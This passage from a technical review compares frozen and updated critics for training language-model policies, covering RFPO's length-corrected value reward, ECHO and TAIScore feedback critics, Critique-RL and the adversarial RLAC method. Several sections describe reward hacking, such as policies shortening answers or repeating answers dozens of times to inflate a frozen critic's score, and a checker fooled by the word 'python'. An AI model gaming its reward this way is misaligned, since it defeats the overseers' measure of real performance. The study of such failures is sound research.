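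In a separate test, Han and colleagues measured how far a policy can usefully move in the direction given by a critic that is not refitted. They moved the starting policy's weights once in that direction, by a set fraction of the total distance that a fully trained policy travels. Moving a quarter of that distance raised accuracy on Game24 by 4.2 points, and moving half of it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Moving the full distance lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. On Countdown, a similar puzzle with varying targets, moving the full distance still raised accuracy by 3.9 points, so how far a fixed critic's direction remains useful depends on the task.

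Tests on a fixed policy may also miss differences that matter in training. Han and colleagues compared a critic that makes one prediction from the average of all positions with one that makes a prediction at every position. The two critics correlated equally well with outcomes and had similar ranking accuracy, but the policies trained with them reached 51.2% and 58.2% on Game24, respectively. When Han and colleagues swapped the critics after 250 updates, each policy moved to the performance level associated with its new critic.

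### RFPO: a frozen value network as the only reward

Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO) uses a frozen value network in place of an answer key. Its developers tested it on mathematics problems with a version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The method has five stages:

1. Train a policy and a value network together with ordinary PPO for 800 steps, using a program that compares final answers with a key. The value network learns from 563,200 marked answers.
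2. Freeze the value network from step 800, and take the policy from step 700 as the starting point for further training.
3. Correct the critic's scores for the length of the answer.
4. Choose a threshold for the corrected score.
5. Train the policy with a reward of 1 for answers above the threshold and 0 for all others, without the answer key.

The length correction was necessary because the critic favoured short answers. Some of this preference was justified, since 92% of the shortest tenth of answers were correct, compared with 14% of those at the length limit. But the score also fell with length among correct answers, from 0.92 to 0.61, and among incorrect ones, from 0.37 to 0.17.

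The developers estimated this length bias from 512 answers by the starting policy, divided into ten bands by length. In each band, they compared the average score of correct answers with the average for correct answers of all lengths, and did the same for incorrect answers. The correction for the band is the mean of the two differences. Treating correct and incorrect answers separately preserves the part of the length preference that is justified.

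Suppose the correct answers in a band of short answers score 0.90 on average, compared with 0.80 for all correct answers, and the incorrect answers in that band score 0.40, compared with 0.26 for all incorrect answers. The differences are 0.10 and 0.14, so the correction is their average, 0.12. Subtracting it turns a short answer's score of 0.60 into 0.48. In a band of long answers with a correction of −0.12, a score of 0.45 becomes 0.57.

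The threshold was 0.5215, which made the share of passing answers equal to the share of correct ones in the sample, 53.5%. In the invented example, the long answer passes and the short one fails, although the short one had the higher original score. On the sample used to set the threshold, the verdicts matched the answer key 93.4% of the time. The correction lowered the critic's AUC from 0.959 to 0.941, because length carries some information about correctness.

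After 300 steps, the developers tested the policies on three math competition sets (two editions of AIME and one of AMC) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The RFPO policy averaged 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with the answer key and 40.0% for the starting policy. These figures come from one saved version of each policy. The AMC set has only 40 problems, so one problem changes its score by 2.5 points.

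Freezing also saved computation, since a training step took 421 seconds instead of 582. A 300-step run used 281 GPU-hours, 107 fewer than PPO with the key. Preparing the critic took about 940 GPU-hours, so if a critic were built only for this purpose, it would take about nine runs to save that much computation. Here, the preparation also produced the starting policy.

### Why the same critic failed with a continuous reward

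The policy exploited the value network when the network's score was used directly as the reward. In an early run with the uncorrected score, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average score rose from 0.19 to 0.70 above the policy's true accuracy, and accuracy on test problems had fallen by 17 points at step 100 and 32 points at step 230. This run used an earlier policy and critic, but answers also became 35% shorter in 87 steps when the run was repeated with the final pair.

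The developers then applied the length correction to different degrees, still without a threshold. They measured its strength as the variation it added among answers to the same problem, relative to the score gap between correct and incorrect answers. On AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%, the results were:

| Strength of length correction | Effect on answer length | Final accuracy | Best accuracy |
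|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% shorter | 17.1% | 23.8% |
| 16% | 4% shorter | 22.1% | 24.2% |
| 34% | 13% longer | 19.6% | 25.4% |
| 56% | 34% longer | 16.2% | 29.2% |

The strongest correction peaked at 29.2%, the highest score of any run and above the 25.0% peak of PPO with the answer key. Some of that lead is luck, since 29.2% is the best of many noisy tests on 30 problems. Adjusting for this lowers the peak to 25.7%, compared with 21.4% to 22.7% for the runs with a threshold. The continuous score therefore probably contained useful information that the threshold discards, but no run kept its gain.

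The decline was hard to detect by comparing the critic's scores with training accuracy. In the run with the strongest correction, the average original score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate on training problems throughout. But by step 250, a typical response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start, and 91% of responses never finished their reasoning.

A binary reward removes much of the incentive, because raising the score of an answer that already passes doesn't increase its reward. Suppose four correct answers to the same problem differ only in length and have corrected scores of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. An algorithm that subtracts the average gives them weights of −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15, so it reinforces the lengths that score higher, even though all four answers are correct. With a threshold of 0.52, all four get a reward of 1, so their weights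 are all zero. RFPO's answers stayed within 13% of their original length for over 300 steps.

The incentive remains for answers near the threshold, where a wrong answer whose score rises from 0.51 to 0.53 gains the full reward. A binary reward also doesn't help if the policy finds a reliable way to get a false pass. The checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" gave binary verdicts, and accuracy still fell to almost nothing. A fixed threshold alone was not enough in RFPO either. Without length correction, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

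Work on other reward models supports using coarser scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers. It proposes grouping scores into a few levels, using repeated runs of the reward model with random parts switched off. Policies trained on the grouped scores exploited the reward less and performed better than those trained on the original scores.

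But coarser scores have drawbacks. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested a cap that treats every score above a limit as equal to the limit. The cap reduced exploitation, but it also removed the distinction between the best answers and acceptable ones, and results were sometimes worse than without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes another drawback. When all answers to a problem get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. Partial credit avoids this but can also be misleading. One search agent given partial credit kept an average reward of 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

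### Ranking held while the threshold drifted

RFPO's developers applied the frozen critic to answers from different points in training, using 1,024 from each point. In the two RFPO runs they checked, the critic's AUC changed by +0.001 and −0.006 per 100 steps over about 310 steps, and neither trend was statistically significant. AUC was also flat for policies trained wholly or partly with the answer key.

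The critic's ranking of answers held up, but its calibration drifted. The threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers moved between 0.33 and 0.64, while the threshold in use stayed at 0.5215. At the start, the share of answers that passed was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. By step 300, the difference was 4.5 to 5.4 points.

Checking some answers against the answer key slowed the drift. When the developers used the key for a random half of the answers and the critic for the rest, the excess among the critic's verdicts ended at 2.6 points. Another option would be to reset the threshold during training, which would need only a few hundred new labels and no change to the critic's weights. The developers recalculated the threshold and length correction before a run with a shorter length limit, but never during a run.

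The evidence for stable ranking has two weaknesses. First, the lack of a significant trend does not rule out a decline. The uncertainty in the less favourable run allows for a fall of about 0.02 per 100 steps, or 0.06 over the whole run. Second, the test used a pooled AUC, which can be high even when the critic is poor at comparing answers to the same problem. In another test, where the critic read only the first 256 tokens of each answer, its pooled AUC was still 0.958, but its AUC among answers to the same problem was 0.526, close to chance.

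The critic was unreliable when the developers limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Only 0.7% of the answers were complete, and only 21% of the answers that the critic scored above the threshold were correct. In a training run with this limit, accuracy on test problems fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. A check that used less compute, in which long answers were cut off at 1,024 tokens, had suggested that 88% of the answers above the threshold would be correct. The policy writes differently under a real limit, so an audit needs answers produced under the same conditions as in training.

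### How far RFPO tests an improving policy

RFPO's critic judged a policy that hardly improved. The policy's average rose to 1.1 points above the starting policy's, and PPO with the answer key gained only 1.8. On the training problems, the success rate rose from about 52% to 53–54%. Averaged over the last ten tests of all three RFPO runs, accuracy was 22.1% on AIME 2026, up from 21.2% at the start, and 72.3% on AMC 2023, down from 73.6%. The starting policy had already trained for 700 steps with the answer key, which may have left little to gain.

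The critic also had a head start, because it came from step 800 and the policy from step 700. It had already learned from 100 further steps of an improving policy, so for at least part of the new run, it may have judged answers much like those in its training data. A developer who freezes a critic early and then improves the policy substantially doesn't have this advantage.

It is uncertain how much freezing the critic early would matter. The developers tested critics from nine stages of the original training on answers by policies from the same stages. For answers to the same problem, the step-100 critic had an average AUC of 0.765, compared with 0.837 for the step-800 critic. No run used the step-100 critic as a reward, so its effect on a policy is unknown. All the results come from one model size and from mathematics problems.

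### What might explain the opposite results

The two experiments differ in many ways at once:

| | Game24 with a frozen critic | RFPO |
|---|---|---|
| How the critic affected the policy | Gradients through the critic | A reward for each answer |
| What training tried to raise | Logits, without an upper limit | The share of answers that pass |
| Data for training the critic | 16,000 attempts by one policy | 563,200 answers by a changing policy |
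| Correction for length | None | Yes |
| Updates with the critic frozen | 1,500 | 310 to 378 |
| Best gain from training with true outcomes | 14.2 points | 1.8 points |

The form of the reward is the explanation with the most direct support, because RFPO's own critic failed when its score was continuous. But the policies trained on that continuous score ended at 16% to 22% on AIME 2026, while the Game24 policy ended near zero. Gradients through the critic may explain the Game24 policy's deeper collapse, since they push the policy directly toward the critic's errors.

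Training length may also matter. After 250 updates, the Game24 policy still solved 78% of its training batch, so a shorter experiment might have made the frozen critic look safe. RFPO's runs ended after 310 to 378 steps, and its excess of passing answers had grown by then. The update and step counts are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models and batches. Neither experiment used a KL penalty, so that cannot explain the different outcomes.

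The larger and more varied training data may have made RFPO's critic harder to exploit. Han and colleagues found that more data did not prevent their frozen critic from being exploited, but they do not report training a critic on answers from a series of improving policies.

No experiment isolates any of these differences. One test would be to train the Game24 policy on a frozen critic's pass-or-fail verdicts, without gradients through the critic, but the policy might change too little to exploit the critic, since a comparable method gained only 3.4 points on Game24 even with the program's true verdicts. A more informative test would freeze RFPO's critic at step 100, start the policy from the same step, and continue training until PPO with the answer key had made large gains.

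## Written feedback from frozen and updated critics

A critic that writes comments can judge correctly and still give advice that doesn't help the policy. Its advice can also go out of date as the policy's mistakes change. Two experiments from 2026 compared frozen and updated versions of such critics, one in simulated environments that score the policy's attempts and one on writing tasks with no answer key. In both, the policy trained with an updated critic did better. But neither experiment tested a critic trained for an early version of the policy and then frozen while the policy improved.

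### ECHO: one attempt, eight comments, eight revisions

ECHO, the method in *No More Stale Feedback*, trains a policy and a critic together on tasks that take many steps. Both start as copies of the same open model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen2.5-7B, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks come from four environments: WebShop (a simulated online shop), ALFWorld (the household text game that Choudhury also used), SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and DeepSearch (questions that require searching through documents). Each training step has four stages:

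1. The policy attempts a task, and the environment scores the attempt.
2. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the score, and writes eight separate comments.
3. The policy tries the task eight more times, each time with one of the comments added to its instructions, and the environment scores these revisions.
4. GRPO updates both models, comparing the eight revisions to train the policy and the eight comments to train the critic.

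ECHO instructs the critic to treat the official score as correct, give at most two pieces of general advice, and write "none" if the attempt earned full marks. The critic therefore never has to decide whether an attempt is good, so ECHO tests only whether the critic's advice helps.

A comment earns the critic this reward:

reward = ln((1 − s_before + η) / (1 − s_after + η))

Here s_before is the score of the first attempt and s_after the score of the revision, both between 0 and 1. The constant η, set to 0.1, keeps the reward finite when the revision is perfect. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of ln(0.20/0.15) = 0.288, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 gives ln(1.00/0.95) = 0.051. The reward for the same gain is more than five times as large near the top, where ECHO's developers expect the remaining faults to be harder to correct.

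GRPO removes much of this difference. All eight comments concern the same first attempt, so they share the same s_before, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation then puts every group on the same scale. If four revisions score 0.95 and four score 0.90, the comments get weights of +1 and −1, as they would with scores of 0.15 and 0.10. The formula changes the weights only when a group has at least three different scores. For revisions that score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the comment that led to the 1.0 gets a weight of 1.53, compared with 1.34 if the reward were the rise in score.

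Even so, the policies did worse when the developers used the simple rise in score. With Qwen3-4B, the result fell from 90.03 to 86.69 on WebShop and from 82.88 to 78.55 on SciWorld, slightly below the 79.14 that GRPO reached without a critic. The developers say the formula helps more on WebShop, where policies come closer to full marks. This holds for Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 3.2 points on WebShop and 2.0 on SciWorld, but Qwen3-4B lost more on SciWorld. These differences may be partly due to chance, since the developers give only one figure per condition and no measure of variation between runs.

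### How the policy's failures changed

To see whether the policy's mistakes changed during training, the developers took three neighbouring checkpoints (saved versions) of the Qwen3-4B policy from each of the early, middle and late phases. They ran all nine on the same held-out tasks and collected the failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial language model, wrote a short diagnosis of each failure. A second model turned each diagnosis into a list of numbers, which t-SNE used to plot the diagnoses on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.

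On WebShop and DeepSearch, the failures from each phase formed fairly compact clusters that moved between phases. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, the failures were more scattered and the phases partly overlapped, though the densest areas still shifted. The developers conclude that training changes which errors are most common and does not merely shrink a fixed set of mistakes.

The maps are weaker evidence than they look. t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but can distort the distances between clusters, and the developers give no numerical measure of the shift. The set of failed tasks also changes between phases. If the policy learns the easy tasks first, diagnoses for those tasks disappear from the later maps, so the maps can shift even if the policy still makes the same mistakes on the hard tasks. Comparing diagnoses only for tasks that the policy failed in all three phases would rule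 this out.

The critic's comments changed too. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro again, the developers sorted them into coarse, middle and fine levels of detail:

| | Phase | Coarse | Fine | Revision resolved the issue raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | 62% | 13% | 75% |
| WebShop | Middle | 35% | 23% | 94% |
| WebShop | Late | 9% | 42% | 95% |
| SciWorld | Early | 69% | 10% | 75% |
| SciWorld | Middle | 39% | 23% | 92% |
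| SciWorld | Late | 12% | 47% | 90% |

The updated critic's comments also remained useful. On WebShop, retrying a task with a comment raised the score by 6.5 points early in training and 7.5 points late, while retrying without one raised it by less than a point in either phase. The developers do not report the same test for a frozen critic, so the results do not directly show whether its advice became less useful as the policy improved.

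### The frozen critic in ECHO had no task training

The developers repeated the experiment with the critic frozen and everything else unchanged:

| Model and environment | GRPO without a critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic | Loss from freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 | 6.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 | 5.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciWorld | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 | 14.30 |
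| Qwen3-4B, DeepSearch | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 | 7.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 83.55 | 84.99 | 89.97 | 4.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 89.50 | 92.50 | 93.75 | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciWorld | 81.24 | 72.19 | 85.63 | 13.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSearch | 42.25 | 42.50 | 46.75 | 4.25 |

Freezing the critic lowered every result. The average loss was 5.98 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.31 for Qwen3-4B, although *No More Stale Feedback* reports 9.25 for the latter. ALFWorld had the smallest loss with both models, and with Qwen2.5-7B the frozen critic beat GRPO there by three points. Yet the paper's summary names ALFWorld and SciWorld as the environments where freezing did the most harm and left the policy worse off than GRPO alone. A frozen critic was better than none in five of the eight comparisons.

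SciWorld is the exception, since the frozen critic left both policies 9 to 11 points below GRPO. The developers suggest that the policy relied too heavily on advice that didn't address the real problem. The scoring rules may have made this worse, because SciWorld fails any attempt that does a main step out of order, so one misleading suggestion can erase all earlier progress. The size of the loss does not match the amount of drift on the maps. Failures moved most clearly on WebShop and DeepSearch, but the loss from freezing the critic was about twice as large on SciWorld, where the phases overlapped.

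A simpler explanation is that the frozen critic had never learned the tasks. *No More Stale Feedback* describes no training of the critic before the freeze, so the frozen critic was apparently the original open model. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 6.12 on WebShop, 0.32 on ALFWorld and 4.50 on SciWorld as a policy. A model that fails almost every task is unlikely to give useful advice on a nearly successful attempt. The experiment therefore compares a trained critic with an untrained one, and does not show what happens when a trained critic becomes stale.

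To separate the two, researchers could train the critic with the policy for the first third of training, then freeze the critic while the policy continues. The frozen critic would have had less training than one updated throughout, so they would also need a third critic that receives the full number of updates, all on attempts by the early policy. If the third critic did worse with the late policy than the continuously updated one, staleness would be the likely cause.

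A cheaper test pairs saved policies with saved critics from different points in training. *CAFE* (2026), which trains search agents together with critics, uses a grid of this kind on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In an invented example, the grid could show either of these patterns:

| Gain in score after a comment | Early critic | Late critic |
|---|---|---|
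| If critics become stale: early policy | 6 | 4 |
| If critics become stale: late policy | 1 | 5 |
| If critics only improve with training: early policy | 3 | 6 |
| If critics only improve with training: late policy | 2 | 5 |

If critics go stale, each policy gains most from the critic of its own period. If the late critic is simply better, it helps both policies three points more than the early critic does. Results from the late policy alone would not distinguish the two cases, because the late critic helps that policy more in both.

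Freezing the critic would save little computing time in ECHO. Training with an updated critic took 12% to 26% longer than GRPO alone, but part of the extra time went to writing comments and making revisions with longer instructions, which a frozen critic would also require.

### Better comments from larger critics brought little extra gain

ECHO relies on an environment that scores every attempt. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* deals with creative writing and research reports, for which no such score exists. Before training any critic, its researchers tested whether a larger one gives more useful advice. On 1,000 prompts from WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, they first replaced a small critic with a large one while keeping the initial response and the revising policy the same. They then kept the comment the same and replaced the policy. These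 are some of the average changes, on a ten-point scale:

| What became larger | Quality of the comment | How fully the revision followed it | Gain from revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic for Qwen3-8B, from 8 to 32 billion parameters | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Critic for Llama-3.1-8B, from 8 to 70 billion | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
| Policy, from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B | unchanged | +1.001 | +0.314 |
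| Policy, from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B | unchanged | +1.094 | +0.322 |

Larger critics wrote comments that a judge rated more highly, but the policies followed them no better on average, and the revisions improved little. Given the same comment, a larger policy improved its draft more. Part of that extra improvement may not come from the comment, since a larger model can improve a draft more without any advice.

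One example shows how a better comment can be less useful. For a martial-arts story, the 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the policy did most of this. The 32-billion-parameter critic suggested coordinated changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated the second comment higher (9.00 vs. 8.33) but gave the policy a lower score for following it (3.50 vs. 8.75), because the policy had adopted a few suggestions without connecting them.

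### TAIScore: giving credit to the comment

A critic that is rewarded whenever the revision improves may get credit for an improvement it didn't cause. For example, it might criticize a story's abrupt ending, and the policy might ignore this but rewrite the opening well. The critic would still earn a reward because the story improved. *CAFE* addresses a similar problem in search, where an agent may succeed because of what it did before or after a useless comment. It compares comments from successful and failed attempts at the same question, made when the attempts had reached the same point.

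The researchers' solution for writing is the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, or TAIScore. The judge, an open model called gpt-oss-120B with about 120 billion parameters, reads the instruction, the first response, the comment and the revision together. It gives four diagnostic scores:

- **Validity:** whether the comment is true of the response, specific, important and possible to act on.
- **Adherence:** whether the revision carries out the comment.
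- **Targeted improvement:** whether the aspect that the comment addresses got better.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the comment and the revision still fit the original instruction.

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which serves as the critic's reward. The judge writes the diagnostic scores first so that they guide the overall score, but no formula combines them.

To test the advice itself, the researchers had Qwen3-8B revise its WritingBench responses once, without any further training of the policy. The first responses averaged 72.33 out of 100:

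| Feedback given to the policy | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the response | +0.97 |
| TAIScore critic's comment on a different response | +0.55 |
| Comment by gpt-oss-120B, not trained as a critic | +1.49 |
| Critic trained to write highly rated comments | +1.90 |
| Critic trained to bring about better revisions | +2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

The trained critics had 8 billion parameters, so training a small critic for this policy helped more than using a model 15 times as large. The second row shows that the gain depended on comments specific to each response, since comments in the same style on other responses led to worse results than no comments.

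### Alternating between the critic and the policy

Training has three rounds of two stages each. In the first stage, the policy stays fixed while the critic trains on 2,000 prompts. The critic writes four comments on the same response, the policy revises the response once for each comment, and GRPO compares the four TAIScores. In the second stage, the updated critic comments on responses by the current policy. The judge compares each revision with the original response without seeing the comment. The researchers then sample 2,000 pairs in which the judge preferred the revision.

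The policy then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ(0.1 × [log(π(revision)/π_ref(revision)) − log(π(original)/π_ref(original))])

Here π is a response's probability under the policy in training, π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy from the start of the round, and σ is the function that turns score differences into preference probabilities. The loss falls as the revision becomes more probable and the original less so. Both probabilities are conditioned on the instruction but not the comment, so the policy learns to write on its first attempt what it previously wrote only after receiving the comment.

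For comparison, the researchers trained a critic once on 6,000 prompts, used it to produce 6,000 pairs and trained the policy on them in a single stage. They did the same with comments from the untrained gpt-oss-120B. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B after training:

| Benchmark | Before training | Untrained 120B critic | 8B critic, trained once | 8B critic, updated each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
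| WritingBench | 72.33 | 75.41 | 75.96 | 76.72 |
| HelloBench, open-ended answers | 34.86 | 36.01 | 36.48 | 39.84 |
| HelloBench, creative text | 39.14 | 50.93 | 53.78 | 54.62 |
| Research reports, key points covered | 71.93 | 73.46 | 75.21 | 76.14 |
| Research reports, overall quality | 81.89 | 82.51 | 82.63 | 83.15 |

On WritingBench, the critic trained once accounts for 3.63 points of the 4.39-point gain, and updating it in each round added the other 0.76. Scores from repeated tests of the same trained policy varied by about 0.1 points on WritingBench but by two to three points on HelloBench, so the 0.84-point difference on creative text could be noise. The repeated tests used new outputs from one trained policy per condition, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

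Human readers saw a larger difference. Three students compared responses to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which policy had written them. A majority preferred the policy trained with the updated critic for 36 prompts and the one trained with the static critic for 5, with 8 ties and 1 prompt without a majority. This comparison is the best evidence that the higher scores reflect better writing, not just an automatic evaluator's preferences.

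It is less clear that updating the critic was the cause. In the single-stage condition, the critic trained on the starting policy and commented only on its responses, so it never had to judge a changed policy. The other condition updated the critic, but it also gave the policy new training pairs from its own latest responses and replaced the reference copy in DPO after each round. Replacing the reference copy may help by itself, as a similar change to the KL penalty did in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment. The missing comparison is all three rounds of policy training with a critic frozen after the first.

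A test of critics trained for other policies comes closer to measuring staleness. The researchers trained three copies of the same 8-billion-parameter critic, one each for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and used each copy to train Qwen3-8B. The gains on WritingBench were 2.29, 2.75 and 3.63 points, respectively, so the critics trained for the two weaker policies produced 63% and 76% of the matching critic's gain. A frozen critic might lose a similar share of its usefulness, because the early policy it was trained for is also weaker than the later one it judges. However, a different model may differ from Qwen3-8B in more ways than an earlier version would. Both mismatched critics produced smaller gains than comments from the untrained gpt-oss-120B, which brought a gain of 3.08 points.

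### A frozen judge above the updated critic

The critic changes in this method, but the judge that rewards it stays fixed. gpt-oss-120B produces every TAIScore and also selects the pairs that train the policy. If it overrates some kind of comment, the critic can learn to exploit that, just as a policy can exploit a frozen reward model. ECHO similarly depends on the official score, and its developers warn that a flawed score could reward the critic for misleading advice.

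To check the judge, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, score 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts, using the judge's instructions. The two models agreed on a best comment for 89.5% of the prompts. When several comments tied for first place, any overlap between the models' top choices counted as agreement. When both models preferred one comment of a pair, they preferred the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices.

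This agreement makes it less likely that the reward reflects preferences specific to one model. But the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote all the comments and revisions in the check. The two judges may agree less often on comments from a critic trained for three rounds to raise gpt-oss-120B's score. Repeating the check after each round would show whether they do. An alternative is to train the critic to name faults that an external check can confirm, as the RLAC method does.

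### Useful advice without accurate judgement

A critic must also identify answers that need no change. ECHO's critic does this using the official score, but a critic without a score has to judge the answer on its own, and a false complaint may lead the policy to spoil a correct answer. *Critique-RL* studied this problem on mathematics questions with answer keys. It first trained a policy to answer questions and revise its answers, then froze the policy and trained only the critic. The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters for both roles.

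They first rewarded the critic only for the result of the policy's revision. One reward was 1 for a correct revision and 0 for a wrong one, and another was the change in correctness. Both made the critic too cautious: the policy spoiled fewer correct answers but corrected few additional wrong ones. A third reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one. This made the critic too aggressive, and the policy corrected more wrong answers but still spoiled correct ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

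An invented example shows how these rewards can favour a critic that does not judge at all. Suppose 75% of the first answers are correct. If the critic reports an error, the policy spoils 10% of the correct answers and repairs 20% of the wrong ones. If the critic approves an answer, the policy leaves it alone. The average rewards are then:

| What the critic does | 1 for a correct revision | 1 for a repair, 0.2 for keeping a correct answer | 1 for a correct verdict |
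|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0.75 |
| Reports an error in every answer | 0.725 | 0.185 | 0.25 |
| Judges every answer correctly | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.00 |

Approving everything scores higher than complaining about everything under the first reward, but lower under the second. Perfect judgement scores highest in all three columns, but it beats the better blanket strategy by only 0.05 or 0.015 when the reward depends on revisions, compared with 0.25 when it depends on the verdict. Rewarding the verdict therefore gives the critic a much clearer incentive to learn to judge.

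*Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages. In stage one, the reward is 1 if the critic's verdict on the first answer agrees with the answer key and 0 if it does not. In stage two, the critic earns 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the critic from stage one. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems:

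| Critic | Correct after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Then rewarded only for revisions (Retroformer) | 44.5% | 65.1% |
| Then rewarded only for revisions (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, stage one | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, stage two | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Critique-RL, second round, stage one | 49.5% | 85.0% |
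| Critique-RL, second round, stage two | 51.0% | 86.5% |

Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods for training critics, and CTRL comes from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Their verdicts were even weaker than they appear from the percentages, because a critic that called every first answer wrong would have been right 63.1% of the time.

The reward for correct verdicts seems to matter more than the order of the stages. The critic reached 47.6% correct revisions and 79.7% correct verdicts without stage one but with the verdict reward in stage two. It reached 47.3% and 77.7% when the researchers kept stage one but removed the verdict reward and the KL penalty from stage two. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, removing them reduced correct verdicts from 69.9% to 61.6%.

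To measure the usefulness of advice separately from judgement, the researchers used the answer key to decide which answers needed revision. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the critics rewarded only for revisions scored between 0.2 points below and 2.8 points above the fine-tuned critic across three sets of problems. Their advice had improved a little on two of the sets, but on MATH only CTRL's had improved. Critique-RL's critic scored 4.9 to 9.1 points higher than the fine-tuned critic, so learning to judge probably helped it give better advice as well. But using the answer key also raised its result on MATH from 48.6% to 53.3%, so its remaining errors of judgement had lowered that result by 4.7 points.

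On harder problems, judgement stayed poor even after this training. The researchers paired a 7-billion-parameter critic with a policy that solved only 6.7% of the problems in the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The fine-tuned critic's verdicts were right 6.7% of the time, the same as if it had approved every answer. Critique-RL raised this to 30.1%, so the critic must still have approved most of the wrong answers. The share of problems solved after revision rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%, partly because a policy that cannot solve a problem gains little from learning that its answer is wrong.

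Keeping the policy fixed also prevents it from learning to use the critic's advice. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) tested this in safety training with a conversation agent that answers users and a feedback agent that comments on its answers. Training only the feedback agent gave worse outcomes than training both. In ECHO, too, the share of comments that the policy successfully acted on rose from about 75% to over 90%, so some of the critic's apparent improvement may come from the policy learning to follow advice.

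The second round of training in *Critique-RL* raised correct verdicts by 3.7 points and correct revisions by 2.4 points, although the policy's weights, and so its failures, had not changed. A critic can therefore improve just by training for longer. An experiment that compares an updated critic with a frozen one has to give both the same amount of training to show that staleness causes the difference.

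## Critics trained to compete with the policy

ECHO rewards its critic when the policy's revision succeeds, so the two models are rewarded together. Adversarial training instead rewards the critic for finding a fault in the policy's answer, and rewards the policy when the critic finds none. Once the policy stops making one kind of mistake, the critic must find another kind to keep being rewarded.

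Training a critic to compete with the policy works only if the critic's judgments can be checked without relying on either model. One approach uses a validator, a program that checks each fault the critic reports. In another, the critic tries to distinguish the policy's answers from an expert's, and its guesses are checked against the known source of each answer.

### RLAC: one suspected error at a time

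Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, consider tasks in which an answer must meet many requirements at once. Every fact in a biography must be true, and a program must handle every possible input. Let R(c) be 1 if the answer meets requirement c and 0 if it does not. The answer is fully correct only if

min over all c of R(c) = 1

An answer is wrong if it fails even one requirement. Checking every requirement takes a lot of work for a biography and is impossible for most programs, so RLAC trains a critic to name the requirement most likely to fail, and the validator checks only that one. In theory, this leads to the same policy as checking everything, provided the critic always finds a failure when there is one. In practice, the critic sometimes names a true fact in a biography that contains three false ones, and the policy then gets the full reward.

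The preprint, *RLAC* (2025), illustrates the critic's task with a flawed paragraph about Albert Einstein. Training would handle it as follows:

1. The policy writes the paragraph, and its second sentence gives Einstein's birthplace as New York City.
2. The critic names sentence 2 and restates the suspected error: Albert Einstein was born in New York City.
3. The validator confirms that sentence 2 makes this claim. Without this step, the critic could win by inventing a false claim that the policy never made.
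4. The validator checks the claim against Wikipedia and finds it false.
5. The critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0.

If the critic had named as an error the true statement that Einstein developed the theory of relativity, it would have earned 0 and the policy 1. The policy writes ten biographies of each person, and the critic names four suspected errors in each. DPO then makes the policy more likely to write the biographies that passed than those that failed, and the critic more likely to name confirmed errors than to make false accusations.

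For code, the critic proposes a test input. The validator runs both the policy's program and a reference solution on it, so the critic doesn't have to work out the correct output. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, or nothing if the list is empty, but the policy's program crashes on an empty list. If the critic proposes an empty list, the two results differ, so the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0.

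### Accuracy and the number of checks

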